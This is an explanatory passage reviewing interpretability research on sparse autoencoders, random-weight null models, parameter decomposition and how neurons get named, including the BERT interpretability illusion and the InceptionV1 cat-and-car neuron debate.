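Researchers also choose how much text to use. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of this choice by training four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and comparing them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

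Reconstruction improved little after the smallest amounts. A classifier that uses a single latent was also about as accurate at every size. Scores for absorption, automated interpretation and editing a single attribute of a named thing rose in some settings and fell in others. But the latents kept changing. The table shows the share of latents in two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, by the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used for seeds.

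| Activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

A looser test finds more matches. For 67% of the latents in the smallest BatchTopK dictionary, comparing encoder directions and comparing atoms both gave the same partner in the large dictionary, however weak the similarity. But such partners can respond to different things. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, for example, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

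Even the strict figures may be too high, because the SAEs probably started from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of latents. The SAE trained on 500 million activations also isn't a list of true features, so the comparison shows how far a dictionary is from converging, not how far it is from the network's concepts.

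The benchmark scores also need some caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the same set of tests on a fixed SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. He estimates that two automated interpretation scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, the score stayed between 0.703 and 0.715 from 5 to 500 million activations, so this variation may be noise.

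One test checks whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, leaves other classes unaffected. Ghosh and colleagues found the test "remarkably insensitive" to the amount of data. But Chanin found that an SAE scores worse on some versions of the test the longer it trains, and advises against using the test at all. The lack of change in scores is therefore weak evidence that 5 million activations are enough. The finding about reconstruction doesn't depend on this test.

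Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. Random sampling leaves every feature about as common as before. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already chosen, so it favours unusual ones. With 5 million activations, the ones it picked were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, so they were stronger as well as more varied.

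SAEs trained on the random sample reconstructed activations better and performed better on most editing tests. But SAEs trained on the unusual activations scored higher on automated interpretation in 79% of comparisons. A researcher who used this score to choose between the samples would usually pick the one that represents the network's ordinary activity less accurately. Both samples were the same size and came from the same text, so the difference comes entirely from how the activations were selected.

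### Fitting the dictionary to a domain

The practical solution is to train the SAE on the kind of text one wants to study, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recommend as a general policy in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Their SAEs for Gemma 2, trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Their example latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and a laboratory test for bacteria. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison include ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

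A linear function of the activation also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error. This fits Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the predictable part of the error contains features an SAE could still learn. O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain needs, but their results don't establish this because they had no complete list of medical features to check against.

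The domain is also narrower than medical text in general. Of roughly 195,000 examples, 183,000 came from medical entrance exams. A feature that matters in doctors' notes or patients' letters could be as rare in this collection as harmful requests are in the Pile. One of the listed latents, labelled "lapse", responds to prolapse of a heart valve and of the uterus, so it may represent a piece of a word more than a medical condition.

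A collection containing only examples of refusal might also be too narrow. In the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked what would happen if an SAE were trained on one. The reply was a guess that the SAE would split features more, because it would have many latents and few concepts to represent. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, but it is consistent with the sparsity penalty, which favors combined latents.

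*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adapts an existing SAE to a new domain, such as debates at the United Nations, while keeping its performance on general web text. The new latents resemble the old ones less than those from competing methods do, which suggests that they add information instead of repeating it. This avoids the loss of performance that Qwen's chat SAE showed on the Pile, but someone still has to notice that a domain is missing.

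Training the SAE on data from the domain makes sense when the researcher knows what she wants to study. It also keeps part of the advantage of not listing concepts in advance, because choosing a dataset of a million conversations restricts the search much less than choosing a concept. The SAE learned latents for the harmful requests in LmSys-Chat-1M even though nobody had labelled them for it.

But with this approach, researchers can no longer claim that the network alone determines which concepts appear. They choose a list of domains instead of a list of concepts, and whatever is rare in those domains will probably be missing. Kissane and colleagues say they had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any question, and that this now seems much less likely. The problem is worst for someone checking a model for unexpected behaviour, because they don't know which text would bring it out.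 Kissane and colleagues could see what the Pile SAE lacked only because they had already computed the refusal direction from labelled examples.

One could also train SAEs on text that the model generates, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) does, on the theory that unfamiliar text produces "fake features" that misrepresent the model. No one then has to choose a text collection, and the activations should stay closer to the model's usual ones. But the loss still averages over the text the model writes, so a concept that it can represent but seldom writes about would remain rare in the training data.

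## Networks with random weights and dictionaries left random

To check whether latents describe what a network has learned or just patterns in the text, researchers can randomize the network's weights and decompose its activations on the same text again.

The randomized network serves as a null model, meaning that it lacks learned structure but is otherwise as similar as possible to the real network. If its decomposition scores as well as the real network's, a high score is not evidence that the method found anything learned, although the real network's decomposition could still be right. If the real network scores clearly higher, its score does reflect something learned, but the dictionary may still divide it up incorrectly.

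### Transformers that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues ran a test like this when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried it on much larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

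- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model whose weights are all random numbers, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice

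For each SAE, they computed automated interpretation scores for 100 randomly chosen latents. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one, but this gap was narrower in larger models. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where they tried it.

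The latents themselves looked quite different. In a model with random weights, one latent's strongest examples all contained the word "small", and another's all contained "tasks", even though the second came from layer 24. The automatic descriptions of the first were "adjectives describing size" and some vaguer alternatives, which make a latent for one word sound like a latent for a concept.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

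H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it generally stayed low.

Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a good description. The control's latents also had high entropy but were active on unrelated tokens, so high entropy isn't enough on its own. One of the trained model's latents, in layer 16, responded to words about funerals and mourning. Its entropy by the paper's measure was 0.54, about the same as that of the control's latents, but its interpretation score was 0.87, far above theirs.

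Heap and colleagues first published this work as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the text. A rare word often expresses a rare concept, but a useful chess idea such as a fork needn't be rare on the board.

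### How random layers can look organised

One possible explanation is that the input already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an activation is 3a + 2b, where a and b are the directions of two features. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(3a + 2b) = 3(Wa) + 2(Wb)

The directions have changed, but the same two features are active at the same strengths. An SAE trained on the result could find Wa and Wb, although W is random and unrelated to either feature.

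Another possibility is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues made artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs could describe these activations much more sparsely than random noise at the same accuracy. The difference was much smaller after both passed through a small network with random weights, which suggests that a random network's outputs look fairly sparse whatever the input. In the same test with real word vectors, both the vectors and matching noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

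They found some support for each explanation but did not determine which matters more in transformers. Under either one, a latent can describe the activations accurately but provide no information about what the network learned.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Another kind of null model leaves the network unchanged but prevents the SAE from learning properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this approach on real language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial data with known features.

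The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 features, of which 20 were active on average. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some atom has a similarity above 0.8 to it. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

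In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common.

These percentages overstate the problem, because common features account for most of the activity. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. The missing features would still matter to someone looking for rare behaviour, and the explained variance does not indicate how many are missing.

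The artificial task may also be unusually hard. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had about one active latent for every 14 dimensions at an L0 of 160. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in Gemma, so it's hard to say which ratio is more realistic. TopK's success in the easier version shows that explained variance can be similar for a nearly perfect dictionary and an almost entirely wrong one.

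### SAEs with random parts

For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each under one of three restrictions. In the first, the atoms stayed at random directions while the encoder learned when to use them. In the second, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could change only each latent's threshold and atom. In the third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

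The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
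| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average interpretation score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose atoms stayed near their random starting values. Each score comes from a single run, so such a small difference may be due to chance. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

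Their results suggest that a respectable score on these tests needs surprisingly little learning, but their summary, that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones, is too strong. No single restricted SAE matches on every measure. Across the three model layers they tested, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

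The editing test hardly distinguished between the SAEs in two of the three layers. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. Its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In that layer, the restricted SAEs seem to have scored close to the fully trained one because none of the SAEs could edit much.

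SAEs whose atoms stay near a random start are also less random than they sound. Let r be an atom's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it. The atom

0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so this atom has learned a great deal about f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any such atom coming within 0.8 of a given feature is practically zero. That is correct, but an atom can be useful for reconstruction and editing without coming that close. The SAEs with completely fixed atoms are a cleaner test, and they did much worse at both.

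Agreement between seeds might distinguish ordinary SAEs from these restricted ones more clearly. Two restricted atoms with different random starts, both turned as far as allowed towards the same feature, would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the seed studies, between 30% and 87% of ordinary latents had a match of at least 0.7, so ordinary training must move many atoms well away from where they started, though perhaps not all. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its atoms had barely turned. This may partly explain why so many latents depend on the seed.

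Some measures do separate trained SAEs from null models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with two null models, an untrained SAE and random activations. Two existing measures, MS and FMS, failed to separate the trained SAEs from the null models on at least one of the two image collections. The paper's own scores, which match latents to human-annotated concepts, dropped sharply for both null models. These scores are useful for evaluation, but they require a list of human concepts, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

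### The same activations in two different networks

The tests with random weights are one case of a more general problem. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help describe the pattern of activations in a layer, while features of the model are the parts that the network's own computations use. The essay argues that methods which decompose one layer in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

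In one of its examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every (x, y) pair in the training data lies on a complicated curve. The network processes x and y as if they were unrelated, but its activations will still contain the curve, and an SAE may learn latents for stretches of it.

Another example in the essay is a layer that helps to compute x². Here is a version with three neurons:

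h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2))

If the next layer computes h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃, the outputs for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9, so the network squares whole numbers up to 3. The output depends only on the activations' component along the direction (1, 2, 2). The activations for these inputs are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and nothing about them identifies that direction.

If the next layer is replaced with one that reads only h₁, the network returns x instead of x², but the activations don't change. Any method that uses only these activations must give the same decomposition for both networks, even though the networks use different directions. More data or a better sparsity penalty can't help, because the missing information is in the next layer's weights.

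One good objection in the comments on the essay was that researchers can change or remove a latent and see whether the output changes as expected, as Anthropic did with the Arabic latent. This helps rule out latents that the network ignores. But the essay's defenders replied that it's hard to tell a true feature from a similar direction, since changing either would have much the same effect.

Another commenter thought it didn't matter whether a dictionary contains "red" and "square" or "red square", because the aim is to translate the network's activity into human terms and either version does that. The reply was that individual neurons also describe the activations completely, yet nobody thinks they are a satisfactory decomposition. The commenter is right if the aim is to learn what information a layer contains. But "red square" can be a good translation without being one of the network's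 own concepts, so this defence gives up the stronger claim that SAEs reveal those concepts.

The essay's defenders accept that they have no conclusive argument, and say this is why the title includes "may be". Their examples show that activations alone can mislead, but not how often this happens in real networks. They recommend using information from several layers, from gradients (how the output responds to small changes in activations) or from the weights. In the example with three neurons, the gradient of the output is (1, 2, 2) whenever all three neurons are active, so it reveals the direction.

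### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition follows the last of these suggestions and splits up the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

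VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent, which measures how much of direction v_c is in the activation and adds that much of direction u_c to the layer's output. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exactly W. Another network, trained alongside the subcomponents, assigns each one a number g_c between 0 and 1 that estimates how necessary it is for a given token.

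To check these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number m_c between g_c and 1 and runs the model again. A subcomponent estimated to be fully necessary (g_c = 1) therefore stays unchanged, while one estimated to be unnecessary (g_c = 0) can stay, shrink or disappear. The model's predictions should hardly change under any combination of these values. VPD picks some combinations at random and searches for others that change the predictions most. The loss penalises changes in the predictions, high values of g_c, and subcomponents that are needed often.

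Testing many combinations of removals catches errors that removing all the unnecessary subcomponents together would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a number in the network and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they seem unnecessary, but removing only one causes an error. VPD therefore has to count both as necessary.

The same test discourages the feature splitting found in SAEs. If VPD replaced one general subcomponent with many narrow ones, each needed for a few inputs, most of them would count as unnecessary on any given input. VPD could then leave them switched on, and together they would distort the output.

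Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million weights. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and each token needed 205 on average. The number used hardly changed when they made between half and four times as many subcomponents available. In contrast, transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents as they got wider. VPD therefore has the advantage that its results depend much less on the researcher's choice of width.

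Many subcomponents were easy to describe. In one attention layer, one subcomponent responded to "it" and another to words that often come before a form of "to be", such as "there". A language model rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders, after the researchers excluded cases where g_c was below 0.1. The researchers also edited the decomposed model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emoticons.

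The decomposition still loses a fair amount. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the subcomponents that VPD considered at all necessary, the loss was 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The predictions also survived only limited attempts to break them. This table shows how far they moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, as VPD searched longer for a damaging combination:

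| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |

Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but nobody has established how much robustness is enough. VPD reconstructed the model better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this clear lead disappeared when both were trained with the same objective.

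VPD uses the next layer's weights, which were the missing information in the example of x². In that example the weights are the single row (1, 2, 2), so decomposing them gives the right direction. But decomposing a larger matrix is ambiguous in the same way as decomposing activations, because many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same weights. To choose among them, VPD favors subcomponents that are seldom necessary, which assumes that a network consists of separate mechanisms and uses only some of them on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that no decomposition would be possible without this kind of modularity, and that they aren't confident their measure of simplicity is the best one.

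The text still matters too, because VPD determines what is necessary by running the model on examples. If a mechanism is needed only for inputs that the examples leave out, its subcomponents will look unnecessary on every example, and VPD is unlikely to separate them from the rest. In an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), VPD's developers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. But the largest result in the paper is for a model about a hundredth the size of the biggest Pythia model that Heap and colleagues studied.

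## Naming what was found: BERT sentences and the cat-and-car neuron

Whether researchers split up activations or weights, they get thousands of numbered parts and have to work out what each one means. A name can be wrong even when the part is real, as with the imagined "tomato" latent, and this has also happened with real networks.

### Songs, dates and business cards

BERT is an early Google language model that can represent a whole sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual numbers in this vector, which they call neurons, stand for. They ran a collection of sentences through the model, sorted them by a neuron's value and read the ones with the highest values.

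The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between collections of text, even though the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, and anyone who saw only these would have called it a song neuron. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, including an air battle in 1940 and talks about a football stadium in 2006. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

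To find out how common this was, they used 164,246 entries from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 entries from Wikipedia in general and 198,085 sentences from novels. Two annotators then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

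| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| At random | 29 | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since random sets of sentences rarely had a pattern that both annotators saw. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

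The result for random directions matters most for learned decompositions. No algorithm had selected these directions, yet people could name them as easily as the neurons. This may be partly because the neurons here are entries in a layer's output, where the axes need not have any special meaning. Still, if a random direction usually gets a sensible name, then a sensible name is little evidence that a learned atom is one of the network's own concepts. The study is small, covers one model, and relies on the researchers' own annotations, but any study of latents could copy its comparison with random directions.

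### Why the top sentences mislead

An example in two dimensions shows how one neuron can seem to have two meanings. Suppose the neuron's value is the first coordinate of an activation. In the Quora collection, questions about songs lie near (5, 8), and everything else has a first coordinate below 4. In the Wikipedia collection, sentences with dates lie near (5, −8), and everything else has a lower first coordinate. The ten sentences with the highest values will then all be about songs in Quora and all contain dates in Wikipedia. The neuron's value is about 5 for both groups, which differ in the second coordinate, and that coordinate doesn't affect the neuron's value.

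Bolukbasi and colleagues found both features of this example in BERT. A linear classifier could accurately identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector, so the collections occupy different regions. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic.

Some sentences are also so unusual that they rank in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained even after removing the furthest 10%.

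The annotators also affected how many patterns were found. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in the same set.

Some of BERT's directions do have a meaning that holds when the text changes. The researchers sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. In a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall from group to group, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In 1.9% of pairs the trend was steady in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. But the words most often involved were ones like "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to guess from ten sentences about songs.

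They advise testing an interpretation on several collections of text. This takes little effort and would have caught the mistake about neuron 221, but it can't reveal a meaning that appears only in text nobody thought to include.

### How a language model names a latent

People can't read examples for millions of latents, so they usually leave the naming to a language model:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
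2. Pick some examples, usually the strongest, and mark how active the latent is on each token.
3. Ask a language model what the examples have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model along with new text, and ask it to predict the latent's activity. It may have to estimate the strength on every token, which researchers call simulation, or only say which passages activate the latent, which they call detection.
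5. Compare the predictions with the real activity to get a score.

Testing on new text guards against descriptions that fit only the original examples, but not against descriptions that miss the weaker activity. Suppose the imaginary latent from earlier, which responds to red circles, is active in 1,000 passages of the new text. Its strength is 10 in 50 passages about tomatoes and 1 in the other 950, which are about buttons, brake lights and so on. The description "tomatoes" then covers only one active passage in 20.

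It still scores well. Squaring the strengths gives 50 × 100 = 5,000 for the tomatoes and 950 for everything else, so a simulation that gets the tomatoes right and predicts zero elsewhere accounts for 84% of the total. It would also be right nearly every time in a detection test that mixes the strongest passages with random text. Only a test that draws active passages from the whole range of strengths would reveal the error.

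A language model may also default to a familiar category, as with the "adjectives describing size" that turned out to be the single word "small". Descriptions can also be wrong because the tool limits what the describer sees. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* mentions a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the text before each token.

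Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its neurons makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone reading only the inputs would see computer security and the Bible and might well call the neuron an arbitrary mixture. Conversely, Anthropic's two latents for the colour green looked alike on their inputs but had different effects.

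### From cats and cars to a V shape

The best-known dispute about a name concerns a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). It became a standard example of polysemanticity, and superposition became the leading explanation for such mixtures.

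Researchers turned to SAEs largely to separate these mixtures. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to the early layers of the same network and reports that they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

Nick Cammarata, one of the people who presented the neuron in 2020, now works at Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that he and others had misread it. The blogger thezvi quotes him describing how he opened the familiar grid of images and asked, apparently for the first time, what single thing they might have in common. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle narrows similarly.

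If the new name is right, other V-shaped things should activate the neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, fox faces and V-shaped flames do, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as activating it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

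These are good tests, because nobody would expect a cat-and-car neuron to respond to a pool table. But they don't show how much of the neuron's activity the shape explains. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Two different neurons would fit that description. One might respond with strength 5 to any V, whether it belongs to a cat, a car or a flame. The other might respond with strength 1 to a plain V and 5 to a cat or a car. Both respond to flames and not to snails, but only the first is simply a V detector. Researchers could tell them apart by measuring their responses to plain drawings of a V, and to cats and cars photographed or edited so that the V disappears.

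Still, the rereading shows how a human habit can affect the way neurons are named. People describe pictures with nouns, so they wrote down "cat" and "car". Cammarata calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He says that when he is stuck, he now asks how he would describe a neuron if he weren't allowed groups of nouns. He has found more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

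If he is right, the field came to believe it had to decompose networks partly because of a naming mistake. He says the same about the one circuit that he and Chris Olah had published as an example of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed later neurons would recover the car from that combination, but he now says none do.

He also blames the architecture of InceptionV1 for making its last layers illegible. After improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had found almost none before. This is an important result if others confirm it, but "easy to interpret" is again a judgement about names. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in toy networks, so the argument for it doesn't rest only on these examples.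 Cammarata disputes that superposition explains much in large networks.

### Ninety percent and 1.7 percent

The essay's most quoted figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

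In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing, so the difference between them can't be read as progress.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Poles |
| Describer | GPT-4 | Newer AI tools |
| Requirement | The description predicts over half of the variance | The pole has one main job |

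The 2023 requirement was much stricter in one respect, because a description could easily identify a neuron's one main function and still fail. A description whose predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the real activity captures 0.7² = 49% of the variance, and the requirement was more than half. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations met this requirement for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

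Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Since the network hasn't changed, the jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different requirement, but we can't tell from these numbers how much each contributed.

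He acknowledges that the 90% is imprecise, since it depends on how many of the weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. The Donald Trump neuron, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron for other voyages and steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, closer to 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples are small. He doesn't think a single score is very important and included one because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

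### The technical companion

In a fuller study published on 10 November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they didn't repeat the audit behind the 90%. But they set out in advance three findings that would have counted against them: neurons with no identifiable role, neurons that take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, and neurons that can't be described precisely enough to predict their activity.

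Tigges and colleagues started with the weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the model depends mainly on strong activations, naming neurons by their strongest examples is a much better method than the tomato example suggests.

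An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), checked how far this result extends by testing 23 open models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they measured the share of its neurons each model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, far more than the 7.8% in the Goodfire study. Although the share was lower in the largest model, the number of neurons needed per token was higher, at about 286,000 compared with about 14,000 in the smallest.

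Part of the difference comes from how the neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. When that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These figures compare different neurons on one token, not one neuron's strong and weak activations, so they don't directly show how much a name based on top examples leaves out. They do suggest that weaker activity matters more in ordinary models.

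Next, Tigges and colleagues counted how many things each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, and grouped its activations into what they call modes. They did this instead of judging whether the inputs look related, because that depends on what one counts as a single concept. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

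For the names themselves, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's strong activations from the description. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put these estimates in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that this procedure could at best have undone.
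- A model wrote new text to match the description. Some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a body of text with 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results, because random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. A broader description, such as "western American states", would probably also distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones. The test with newly written text is harder to pass with a wrong name. A name unrelated to the neuron would fail it, but the test can't rule out other meanings. If neuron 221 in BERT had been called a song neuron, for example, newly written questions about songs might have raised its value.

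### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded soon after the essay appeared, before the companion was out. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

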